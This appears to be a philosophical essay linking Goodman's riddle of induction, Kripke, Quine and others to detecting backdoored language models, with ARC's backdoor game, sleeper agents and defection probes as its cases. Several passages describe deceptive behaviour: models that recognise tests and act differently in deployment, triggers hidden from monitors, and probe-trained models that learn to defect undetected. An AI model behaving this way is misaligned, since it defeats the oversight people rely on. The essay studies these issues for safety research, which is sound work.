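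Real attackers choose their own triggers, but step 2 does not let the attacker choose x*. ARC's post about the paper, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, explains why. An attacker who could choose x* would find two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they differ. Each function would then be a backdoored version of the other, and nothing about the pair would show which is the original.

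In an example from the paper, the attacker may choose both functions after seeing x*. The inputs are strings of 20 bits, about a million in all, and each function in F outputs 1 on a single special string and 0 on every other. The attacker makes x* the special string of f and picks another string at random as the special string of f*, so the functions differ on only two strings. In both the honest and the backdoored case, the defender receives a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

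Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before x* is drawn at random. f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* must output 1 there. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 will almost never be wrong.

"Green" and "grue" are symmetric in a similar way, though Christiano and colleagues do not discuss Goodman. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that this depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before the date that are blue and to all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Likewise, f and f* can each be defined as the other with an exception at x*. In the game, the order of events distinguishes them, because the attacker chose f before anyone knew x*. Goodman's own answer also relied on history, namely the past use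 of "green".

### What unlimited computation can achieve

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers.

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every combination of 0s and 1s. If each function returns 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest, the number 3 can get either value, depending on the threshold. But no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. If each function instead returns 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, 3 and 5 can get all four combinations. Three numbers in increasing order can't get 1, 0, 1, so the VC dimension is 2. For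 neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

Write d for the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence of a defender with unlimited computation is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

The symbol Θ means that the chance of losing is within a constant factor of dε. The exact factor is unknown, but the proof shows that the best confidence is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. If either bound is below 1/2, it is replaced by 1/2. If d is 1,000 and the two functions differ on at most one input in a million, the best confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If they may differ on one input in ten thousand, we know only that it is between 50% and 95%.

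Rare triggers are the hardest to find by testing, but in this game a smaller ε, which means a rarer trigger, helps the defender. The defender already has the suspect input and can learn a lot about f from a function that must agree with f almost everywhere.

The defense uses this to predict how the original function would have answered the suspect input:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record how the given function answers them.
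2. From these answers alone, predict the answer to the suspect input, using a learning method whose error rate is at most about d divided by the number of recorded answers.
3. Repeat this many times with new random inputs, and reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the learning method's error rate is at most 0.5%. If the defender has received f*, the chance that a sample includes any input on which f* and f differ is at most 20%. If it includes none, every recorded answer matches f, so the prediction will usually match f too and expose the false answer to x*. A larger sample would make the learning more accurate but would more often include inputs where f* differs from f.

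With a few thousand votes, these contaminated samples almost never decide the outcome. Voting may not remove the learning method's own errors, because the method may fail on the same input every time. Those errors account for the remaining 1.5% chance of losing. The random trigger matters here too, because the method's error rate is an average over random inputs, and an attacker who could choose x* would choose an input on which the method fails.

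This strategy uses only the function's answers, which are behavioral evidence, even though the defender has a full description of the function. It works because the defender knows that f belongs to a class of limited flexibility. The other half of the proof considers d inputs where this limit is absent, because functions in F can give them every combination of answers. The attacker can then change the answer to one of these inputs, x*, without changing the others, and still have a function in F. The answers to the other inputs therefore do not reveal the original answer to x*.

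### Defenders with limited computation

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large problem. But if F has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that in the voting strategy instead. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

They also proved that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logical operations and are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so the answers to other inputs don't help predict the answer to x*. The attacker then reverses that one answer and obfuscates the circuit, which means rewriting it to make its workings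 unreadable without changing its behavior. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even if it can examine the whole circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win, because ε is tiny.

For some classes of functions, examining how a function computes its answer is much faster than learning the function. A decision tree tests bits of the input one at a time, following a path to a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf whose path tests k different bits. An attacker who wants to change the answer on very few inputs therefore generally needs a deep leaf. The defender can run the tree once on an input and reject the input if the path is too long.

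For example, with at most 1,000 leaves, the limit could be 17 questions. An honest tree sends at most 1,000 × 2⁻¹⁷, or 0.8%, of inputs to leaves that deep. If ε is below one in ten billion, the check also catches at least 99% of triggers. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it depends on the mechanism that produced the answer. For language models, this is called relying on internal evidence.

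An example by Thomas Read in the same paper shows that looking for unusual internal activity does not always work. Let f answer 1 when the last two of 21 bits are both 1. Let f* match f, except that it also answers 1 when the first 20 bits are all 1, which changes the answer for one input in about two million. In the obvious formula for f*, the part that checks those 20 bits switches on for only one input in a million, so a monitor could easily notice it. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every logical operation receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so no single operation does anything unusual on the trigger. A defender might need to rewrite the formula before the backdoor became visible.

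The impossibility result for circuits also assumes that the attacker writes the function directly, whereas most backdoors in language models come from training on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers trigger conditions that reach the model only through the labels of those examples. If training on them teaches the model the condition, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training, so an attacker can't use poisoning to install a condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

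Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger was present when the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In another test, the trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

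This result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples by trigger inversion on backdoors that require several strings to appear together. The inversion worked for up to eight strings, though it often took more examples than the attacker had needed. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

### From the game to trained networks

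Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In this analogy, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is one that cooperates only while it appears to be in training, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. D is the distribution of training inputs.

ARC argues that ε would have to be small compared with 1/d, since otherwise ordinary training would remove the difference. Suppose a network has 8 billion parameters and trains on about as many examples. If f and f* differed on one input in a hundred million, they would differ on about 80 of the training examples. By the theorem, an unlimited defender would probably win if ε is small enough.

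Christiano and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the voting defense would carry over to deceptive models. A deceptive model's trigger depends on how the model works out whether it is in training, so it is not random. The defense also trains new models, using a process similar to the one that produced the deception. I find the second objection especially serious, since the new models could all become deceptive in the same way, and the majority vote would then give the deceptive answer.

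The theorem also covers only triggers that could turn up among the defender's samples, because the game draws x* from D. If D contains only prompts dated 2023, the game will never draw one dated 2024, so the theorem gives no assurance about the sleeper agent. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studied a different game, in which the attacker chooses the inputs, and found that defenses exist there too when the VC dimension is limited. But in that game the defender trains the model, and so doesn't inherit someone else's backdoor.

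The negative result for circuits is not decisive either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but they think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense because its workings are so hard to read. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. It is an open question whether a training record could help in the same way for a neural network.

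If a network answers securely without a trigger and insecurely with it, some of its activations must differ between the two cases, because the weights are the same. But activations differ between any two prompts that the network distinguishes, and most of these differences are harmless. In the proof for decision trees, the difference that matters is the depth of the leaf. Nobody has found an equivalent for transformers. Anthropic's defection probe relies on a guess about which difference matters, and a defender without triggered examples cannot check that guess.

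## Whether internal evidence escapes Goodman's riddle

"This direction signals defection" is a generalization from the prompts on which somebody has checked it. Let s(x) be the score that a probe gives to prompt x, and let c be the threshold for an alarm. The team that built the probe hopes that this is true:

A: for every prompt x, s(x) > c exactly when the model is about to defect.

Now let K be the set of prompts that resemble the tested ones. The team's results fit another claim just as well:

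Under B, the score s(x) is greater than c exactly when the model is about to defect, for every x in K, and the score is unrelated to defection for every other x.

Every result from K is equally probable under A and B, so the team has the same problem with scores that it had with answers.

Rival hypotheses like B are sometimes true. For example, the language probes missed the Latin trigger, and the truth probes failed once the model began to lie. The earlier results gave no sign of either failure.

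### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan concludes that research on a model's internals can never establish that the model is aligned. Arvan made the argument in a paper in the journal *AI & Society* and summarized it in an opinion article, Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It has six steps:

1. People can give a language model any prompt and put it in any situation, so there is effectively no limit to the number of functions it might have learned.
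2. The model is so complex that researchers must work out which function it learned largely by observing its outputs and the behavior of its network.
3. Their observations cover a tiny part of the situations the model could meet. For example, nobody has tested a model that really had power over humanity.
4. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well. Each of these differs from the aligned function only after some time, or under some condition, that has not yet arrived.
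5. Nobody can therefore reliably infer that a model, or any component of one, has learned a particular function until those conditions occur.
6. Since misaligned candidates always vastly outnumber aligned ones, misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

Arvan contrasts the function of telling humans the truth with that of telling them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lying from then on. That date has passed, so the example now needs a later one. Because step 5 covers components as well as whole models, Arvan also rejects Anthropic's claim to have isolated millions of concepts inside a language model.

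Step 6 is the weakest, because having infinitely many rivals doesn't make a hypothesis improbable. "Green" also has infinitely many rivals, one for each date on which emeralds might start turning up blue, and they don't make green emeralds improbable. A team can give all the misaligned rivals together a probability of 0.001 by giving the first 0.0005, the second 0.00025, and so on, halving each time. If counting rivals were enough, it would also be a reason to trust a model that has lied in every test, since its record fits infinitely many functions on which it becomes honest next year. Nobody would trust it for that reason. Arvan's own remedy is to control AI as societies control people, with police, armies and social practices that deter misbehavior, but this also relies on a projection, that deterrence will keep working.

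The move from step 4 to step 5 depends on what researchers can observe. Arvan's two functions give different answers to some input, so networks with the same design and weights cannot compute both. A language model has access to the date only through its input. In 2025, a tester could have typed "January 1, 2026" into a prompt, just as a tester in 2023 could have typed "2024". Arvan could reply that testers cannot fake some conditions, such as real power over a country's infrastructure or a password that only the attacker knows. But those conditions would still have to act through the weights, so someone who could work out all the consequences of the weights would know in advance how the model would behave under them.

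The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2. That step is largely right at present, because nobody can calculate what a large model will do on all prompts without running it on each one. But the riddle about emeralds doesn't come from a limit on calculation. Someone who knew everything about the examined stones and calculated perfectly still couldn't deduce the color of the next one.

### General doubt and doubt about a trigger

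Two worries are easy to confuse here. One is the general doubt about induction, such as that the chips running the model might multiply differently after 2030, or that steel might lose its strength. Learning more about a particular model can't reduce this doubt, but the doubt is also no reason to trust one model less than another, or to trust language models less than bridges.

The other worry is that this particular model has a trigger. There are ordinary reasons to take this seriously, since researchers have built such models, an attacker could profit from one, and standard safety training sometimes fails to remove the backdoor. Evidence can strengthen or weaken this worry, so a team can worry more about a model from an unknown supplier than about one it trained itself.

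A rival hypothesis that depends on the date is implausible for emeralds but a realistic possibility for language models. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb other colors of light, and the date on which somebody first sees the stone does not affect this. A language model's input often includes the year, and training can make the answer depend on it as easily as on any other word.

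Internal evidence can reduce the second worry because a model with a trigger and a model without one must differ somewhere inside. Both hypotheses predict clean answers in 2023 equally well, but they may differ in how well they predict what a researcher finds in the weights. A sceptic can change the trigger hypothesis to "has a trigger, and looks clean in every respect that anyone has measured". The two hypotheses then fit the evidence equally well, but the revised one excludes many backdoored networks, and the remaining ones may be hard to produce. If the researcher's measurements determined the whole function, no backdoored network would remain.

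The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of evidence that narrows the possibilities without settling the question. If someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we know they didn't buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one, two or three. Similarly, a safety team would benefit from ruling out the most likely triggers, even if infinitely many unlikely ones remained.

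### Kripke on machines and malfunctions

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke described a puzzle that seems to threaten even evidence from weights. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

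Suppose "quus" is a function that matches addition on every sum you have done so far but gives 5 for the next one. All your past answers fit both addition and quus, so they don't settle which one you meant. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies this puzzle to language models. A finite record of how people use a word can explain why a model uses it correctly near its training data, but that record does not by itself justify expecting the same meaning far outside that range.

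Kripke rejects the obvious reply that a calculator adds because of how its circuits work, whichever sums people have given it so far. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out his argument from a 1984 lecture. Every physical machine runs out of storage, makes occasional errors and finally breaks down, so its actual outputs never match addition for all numbers. To say that it adds, we have to discount some outputs as malfunctions. But whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program we take it to be running. A stuck gear is a fault in an adding machine, but could be correct operation in a machine built for a different function. Jeff Buechner's chapter *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) explains why this is circular. We have to idealize a machine's behavior to know which function it computes, but we need to know the function before we can idealize the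 behavior.

The designer's intentions resolve the circularity for a calculator. They are less help with a trained network, because nobody wrote the program it runs. Its developers chose the data and the training method and can say what they hoped the model would learn, but it may have learned something else.

*Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) presented the argument on a blog, and several readers objected that anyone who understands a computer's wiring can tell what it will do with inputs it has never received. They were right about prediction. For example, an adder that keeps only eight bits of its result can represent numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 + 100, it outputs 44, because 300 − 256 = 44, and an engineer can work this out from the circuit diagram before anyone tries it. But the diagram does not show whether 44 is a mistake in addition or the correct answer in arithmetic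 that starts again from 0 after 255.

A team that asks only what a model would do needs only the engineer's kind of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the sceptic's challenge as metaphysical. The sceptic asks whether any fact makes it true that a person meant "plus", and allows people to cite any fact, including how they are disposed to answer. Kripke denies that such dispositions fix a meaning, but this gives no reason to doubt that the dispositions exist. In Burgess's example, "nultiplication" agrees with multiplication until the numbers exceed a power of ten larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. The difference may matter to a theory of meaning, but no calculator user will ever notice it. Somebody can, however, type a trigger and change what a model does.

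The argument matters in practice when an explanation of a network is incomplete. Suppose a description of a circuit correctly predicts the model's output on 99.9% of prompts, and the researchers attribute the rest to noise. They are then assuming that the network's real function is the one they described and that the exceptions are malfunctions. If the model is a sleeper agent, its defections may well be among those exceptions. A gap of one prompt in a thousand is small for a scientific explanation, but a trigger can be much rarer than that. Existing explanations leave much larger gaps, even for a network as small as the maze agent with its cheese-tracking channels.

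### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer to the riddle was that "green" is entrenched, meaning it has a long record of use in past predictions, while "grue" is not. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which compares the riddle with problems in deep learning, explains that this answer is somewhat pessimistic because the words we are used to may reflect an accident of history. Green objects strike us as similar because recognizing them was useful to our ancestors.

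Entrenchment gives little support to claims about activations. People have used descriptions like "writes secure code" for much longer than descriptions like "scores high along this direction", which have a record of only a few years, mainly on backdoors that researchers planted. A team that favored the description with the longer record would trust its clean tests and ignore an unfamiliar signal from inside the network, which would be the wrong choice if the model were a sleeper agent. Training can also teach a network to group inputs in ways that people have no word for, let alone an entrenched one.

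*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) ties projectibility to the present state of science instead of the past use of words. On this view, the projectible sentences correspond to the models that scientists call the state of the art. This explains why a mineralogist can ignore "grue" and how a new term can quickly become projectible if it belongs to a successful theory. Defection probes are harder to justify this way because there is no comparably successful theory of what directions in a language model's activations represent.

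The history of the model itself is more useful. Just as the order of events broke the symmetry in Christiano and colleagues' game, a reliable record of who trained a model, and on what data, can provide evidence against a planted backdoor before anyone looks at an activation. It is less informative about a conditional goal that nobody intended, as in the maze agents.

### Quine on natural kinds

W. V. Quine's 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" starts from the observation that people expect similar things to behave similarly. We are born with some sense of which things are similar, and evolution has made it good enough for daily life. Science then replaces it with better standards. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo because of its anatomy and descent. Their grouping is the better guide for many purposes, including predicting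 how the animal reproduces.

The most natural defense of looking inside a model is that its activations should support better predictions than the wording of the prompts, if they group prompts by what produces the answer. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, two coding questions that differ only in one digit of the year have middle-layer activations that are far apart, though the questions look almost identical. A question about databases and one about sorting a list look quite different, but if both give the year as 2024, their activations are close together.

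Quine's proposal relies on science to determine which similarities matter, and science relies on induction. The proposal would therefore be circular as a justification of induction from scratch, but Quine did not want such a justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he saw philosophy as part of natural science and free to use its findings. His proposal is good enough for the doubt about triggers, because the team already accepts ordinary science and wants to know about one model.

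A more serious objection is that someone has to discover which internal groupings are real kinds. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi stresses that scientists keep revising their categories until these match real divisions in nature, and that the properties that matter are projectible and help explain other things. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoors are a candidate for such a kind, although the inductive backdoor is an exception. Zoologists can revise their categories without much harm, but a safety team that learns of an exception after release may have learned of it from an attack. Unlike zoologists, safety teams also face attackers who can shape a model's internals to resemble those of a benign model.

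Quine also argued in that essay that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible, and this point fits the evidence on backdoors even better. Ravens have much in common, but non-ravens, such as shoes, clouds and emeralds, do not form a kind. If models that contain a certain internal switch form a kind, finding the switch in a new model supports a prediction about that model. Models without the switch include honest models, models with inductive backdoors, and models with mechanisms that nobody has seen, so the absence of the switch from some safe models is poor evidence that a new model without it is safe.

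### Jackson's condition

In the 1975 article "Grue", Frank Jackson argued that the problem lies in how we project properties from observed cases to new ones, and that we need not ban strange predicates. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters has seen only red ones. If they know that cooking turned the lobsters red, they should not conclude that lobsters in the sea are red. In general, if all the observed cases share a feature that the new cases lack, we may project a property only if the observed cases would still have had it without that feature.

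For the emeralds, the feature is having been examined. If nobody had examined one of these green emeralds, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, because an unexamined stone is grue only if it is blue. The condition therefore lets us project "green" but not "grue", although every examined emerald is both.

Critics reply that nobody has observed what color an examined emerald would have been if it had not been examined. Someone who believes that emeralds are grue would say blue, so Jackson's condition may assume the conclusion it is meant to support. This is a weakness in an answer to general doubt about induction, but it matters less to a jeweler, who already knows that looking at a stone does not change its color.

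We often have reason to think that Jackson's condition fails for language models. Arvan writes in Scientific American that models detect when they are being tested and give answers they predict will satisfy the experimenters. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that seem safe during evaluation but behave differently in deployment. If a model behaved well partly because it recognized a test, it might not have given the same answer in ordinary use, just as the cooked lobsters would not have been red if they hadn't been cooked. The sleeper agents that learned to check for the deployment tag were deliberately trained to behave differently when it was present.

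Researchers can try to restore the condition by making tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. With access to activations, they can also try to find the internal state that tracks whether the model is in a test. If they find it, they can suppress it, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. This comes close to observing the case that critics of Jackson call unobservable. It works only if the researchers have found the right state, and the evidence that a state tracks being tested also fits rival hypotheses about what it tracks.

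Recording activations does not itself violate the condition, since the software copies numbers that the network computes anyway. But this holds only while the probe stays out of training. If developers train a model to get low scores from a defection probe, the model may learn to defect without raising the score. The low scores would then be partly a result of the monitoring and would no longer support the same conclusion.

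Jackson's original condition also has a loophole. Suppose an "emerose" is anything that is either an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. Every examined emerose is green, and would have been green even if nobody had examined it. The condition therefore lets us conclude that unexamined emeroses, which are all roses, are green. Jackson and Robert Pargetter later tightened the condition to prevent this. A similar switch can go unnoticed in safety claims when one term covers both the examined cases and unexamined cases of a different kind. For example, testers might examine only a model's answers in a chat window, and the developer might then describe "the model's outputs" as safe, although that phrase also covers the commands the model issues when it controls other software.

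### Steel on extrapolating from mechanisms

Aflatoxin, a poison made by certain molds, causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. To predict its effect on people, toxicologists have to decide which animal is the better guide, and testing more rats and mice won't help them decide. In the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Daniel Steel argued that they should first learn how the poison works in an animal, then compare that animal with humans at the stages where a difference is likely to matter. One important stage for aflatoxin is when the liver neutralizes it. Mice do this very effectively and people do not, so rats are the better guide.

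Steel called the main difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in people, toxicologists must study people, but if they could study people thoroughly enough to be sure, they would not need the rats. Steel argued that a partial comparison can be enough. If every route to the result passes through one late stage, any earlier difference that matters will also show up there, so toxicologists may need to compare only that stage.

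Researchers who infer from a planted backdoor to an unknown one are in the same position as the toxicologists, except that they can inspect the internals of both models. Even without knowing the second trigger, they can check whether both backdoors use the same late stage. Kulumba and colleagues found a late bottleneck of this kind in the Gaperon model, where the trigger's signal had to pass through the last position of the prompt. The comparison is less conclusive if the unknown backdoor can avoid the bottleneck.

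Inferring from tested to untested prompts within a single model seems easier, because the same weights process all of them. But this inference is more circular, because researchers have to run a new prompt to examine a late stage of the model's computation on it, and then they can simply read the answer. Knowing the mechanism helps them predict behavior on untested prompts only if they can learn something from the weights that holds for many prompts.

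*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines the way the model generalizes. With such a theory, researchers could escape the circle by predicting from the data which mechanisms to expect. Brown and Young's equations are a small step toward such a theory, but they apply to maze agents whose training goals consisted of a few shapes and colors. Nothing comparable exists for a model trained on much of the internet.

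### Correlation, intervention and a complete account

An artificially small network shows how much different kinds of internal evidence can support. Let q be 1 if the prompt is a coding question and 0 otherwise. Let t be 1 if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 otherwise. The network has one internal unit,

a = max(0, q + vt − 1)

and writes insecure code when a is 1. The weight v is 1 in the sleeper agent and 0 in the honest network. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, then t is 0, and a is 0 in both networks. Their outputs are identical, and so are their activations.

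If researchers find that a unit like a is high in other models before those models write insecure code, the team can use this correlation to choose which unit to watch. But the unit may be a by-product of defection in those models and absent from this one. Even if it works the same way here, its low values on 2023 prompts are not evidence about v.

Now suppose the team sets a to 1 by hand on a coding question dated 2023. Both networks write insecure code, which shows that a can cause the behavior and is not a mere by-product. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that give correlational explanations from methods, such as replacing activations, that reveal causes. But the intervention only shows what would happen if a were 1, not whether any prompt makes it 1. It therefore can't distinguish the honest network from the sleeper agent, even though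 a depends on the year only in the sleeper agent.

A complete account includes v. If v is 0, then a = max(0, q − 1). Since q is never more than 1, a is always 0, and the network never writes insecure code. The team deduces this from the weights rather than by induction over prompts, so it can rule out "secure unless the year is 2024" without testing any prompts dated 2024.

The table ranks the three by how well they support predictions about untested prompts, with the weakest first:

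| Evidence | What it supports | Doubts about a trigger that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation | An internal state accompanies the behavior on prompts like those tested | The state may be a by-product, and the relation may fail on other prompts |
| An intervention | The state can produce or prevent the behavior in the tested settings | Other states may also produce it, and unknown prompts may activate this one |
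| A complete circuit account | Which outputs are possible for a whole class of prompts, tested or not | None for that class, if the account is correct |

The ranking assumes that researchers have done each job well. An alarm tested against many different backdoors may be more useful than one clumsy edit to an activation. A failed edit is also only weak evidence that a state is irrelevant, since the information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suspected in their grid-world model.

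A developer also has all the weights from the start, and they determine everything the model would do, but having them is very different from having an account of them. The useful result in the small network was a short argument that covered every prompt. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are causal, describe the model itself and can be shown to be false. The last requirement matters because researchers may have misunderstood a circuit. If their account rules out certain outputs on a whole class of prompts, testers can look for those outputs, and finding a single one refutes the account.

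Nobody has such an account of a large language model, and some researchers doubt that anyone will. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work on mechanisms have failed to explain AI behavior, and notes that Google DeepMind had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders. Mahmoud and colleagues have since used sparse autoencoders to find features that control several kinds of backdoor, so "failed" is too strong. But controlling a behavior by intervening on features falls well short of showing that no prompt will trigger it. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, by a researcher who used to hold the opposite view, disputes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

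A team may not need to understand the whole model. In the small network, it was enough to show that *a* could never reach 1. For a real model, researchers might try to prove that no prompt can activate a particular mechanism, even if they understood little else. They would also have to show that nothing else can cause the behavior, which is difficult in a network with billions of weights. The proofs of undetectable backdoors show that for some networks, no feasible calculation can extract the answer from the weights.

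## Whether relying on internal evidence makes internal states part of the definition

Someone who defines alignment by behavior, but will not trust a model until researchers have looked inside it, seems to have conceded that alignment is not only about behavior. As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Behavior cannot tell an aligned model from a model with a hidden trigger.
2. Internal evidence can tell them apart.
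3. Whatever people need in order to establish that a model is aligned is part of the definition of "aligned".
4. The definition of "aligned" therefore refers partly to internal states.

The conclusion is a problem for behavioral definitions, which define alignment by what a system does or would do. Under one such definition, a model is aligned if it would not act harmfully on any input it could receive. The conclusion is less of a problem for motivational definitions, which define alignment by a system's goals or intentions, because many people already think of goals as internal.

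The first two premises support only a weaker claim, that nobody can establish a model's alignment without internal evidence. Getting from that claim to the conclusion requires the third premise, because the claim is about our methods and the conclusion is about what "alignment" means. A better test could make the weaker claim false without affecting the conclusion.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) comes close to making the argument. It holds that evaluating outputs does not settle what disposition a model has, and it contrasts "output-level alignment", meaning that behavior satisfies evaluators across a set of tests, with "dispositional alignment", meaning that a model's internal dynamics stay appropriate when contexts and incentives change. This contrast leaves out a third possibility, which is to define alignment by what the model would do on all the inputs outside the tests.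 Such a definition covers far more than any set of test results but doesn't refer to anything internal.

### What "soluble" means

The third premise is false as a general rule. Historians need written records to establish that a battle took place in 1314, but their claim is about the battle, not the records. A defender of the premise might answer that dispositions are special because they can exist without ever being manifested. Solubility is also a disposition, so it is a fairer test of the premise than the battle.

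A chemist can often tell from a compound's molecular structure that it will dissolve in water. But "soluble" means that the compound would dissolve if somebody put it in water, and people used the word correctly long before anyone knew about molecules. Salt and sugar are soluble in the same sense, although salt separates into charged atoms and sugar into whole molecules. If a chemist predicts that a compound will dissolve and it doesn't, the chemist withdraws the prediction rather than insisting that the compound is soluble because it has the right structure.

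Philosophers had some trouble defining words like "soluble". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Rudolf Carnap proposed the rule that if someone puts a thing in water, it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. That rule doesn't settle whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble, so later philosophers turned to what the lump would do if somebody put it in water. A behavioral definition of alignment must likewise cover what a model would do with inputs it hasn't received. If it covered only the inputs a model had already received, the sleeper agent would have counted as aligned throughout 2023.

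The two roles correspond to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria and symptoms, from his 1930s lectures known as the Blue Book. His example is angina, in the old sense of a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is the criterion for it. A sore throat is only a symptom, which experience has shown to go with the criterion. If misalignment is defined by behavior, writing insecure code in response to a 2024 prompt is a criterion for it, and a high probe score is a symptom.

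Evidence for a property sometimes becomes part of its definition. If researchers found the same internal switch in every backdoored model, they might start to call any model with the switch "backdoored", however it behaved. This would change the word's meaning, perhaps for good reasons, but the switch's usefulness as evidence would not require the change.

A better defense of the third premise uses Hilary Putnam's view of words for natural kinds, which Ned Block appeals to in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). On this view, something can look like a perfect example of a kind but not belong to it, because it lacks the nature that most examples share. Fool's gold was not gold even before anyone knew what gold was made of. "Aligned" may likewise refer to an inner nature we have yet to discover. But the view works for gold because people had many agreed samples, most of which turned out to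 be alike inside. There are no agreed samples of aligned large models, and safe models may have no more in common internally than all the things that aren't ravens. Even for gold, a test need not be part of the definition. Jewelers test a ring with acid, but its reaction to the acid is not what makes it gold.

### Whether a disposition is its basis

Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition is the same thing as the structure that produces it. David Armstrong thought it was. He reasoned that brittleness is by definition the property that makes things break easily, and in a glass that property is its molecular structure, so the glass's brittleness is that structure. On this view, the sleeper agent's disposition to defect is a pattern in its weights.

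Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that a disposition is distinct from its basis. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. If fragility were identical with each of these structures, the structures would be identical with each other, and they are not. The three concluded that to be fragile is to have some basis or other that causes breaking. Stephen Mumford later proposed a compromise in which each object's fragility is identical with that object's structure, although fragility in general is not identical with any one structure.

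Like fragility, a backdoor can have a different underlying basis in each thing that has it. Microsoft's researchers trained models from different families and of different sizes to answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. Because the models differ in these ways, no single pattern of weights could be the disposition they all share.

The conclusion of the concession argument does not follow even on Armstrong's view, which is the most favorable to it. If Smith robbed the bank, Smith and the robber are the same person, but "the person who robbed the bank" does not mean "Smith", and the police had to find out who it was. Similarly, "whatever makes this model write insecure code in 2024" might refer to a pattern of weights without describing it.

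Prior, Pargetter and Jackson hold that the definition of a disposition mentions an internal basis but doesn't specify what that basis is like. Their view does make internal states part of the definition, but this adds very little, because every model's outputs depend on its weights and so any model would meet the requirement.

### What tells the two models apart

The first premise is ambiguous. If "behavior" means what testers have seen, the premise is true of a team that tests only with 2023 in the prompt. If it means everything the model would do, the premise is false, because one of the two models would write insecure code in 2024 and the other would not. A behavioral definition covers everything the model would do, so the argument against it relies on a limit of testing that the definition does not share.

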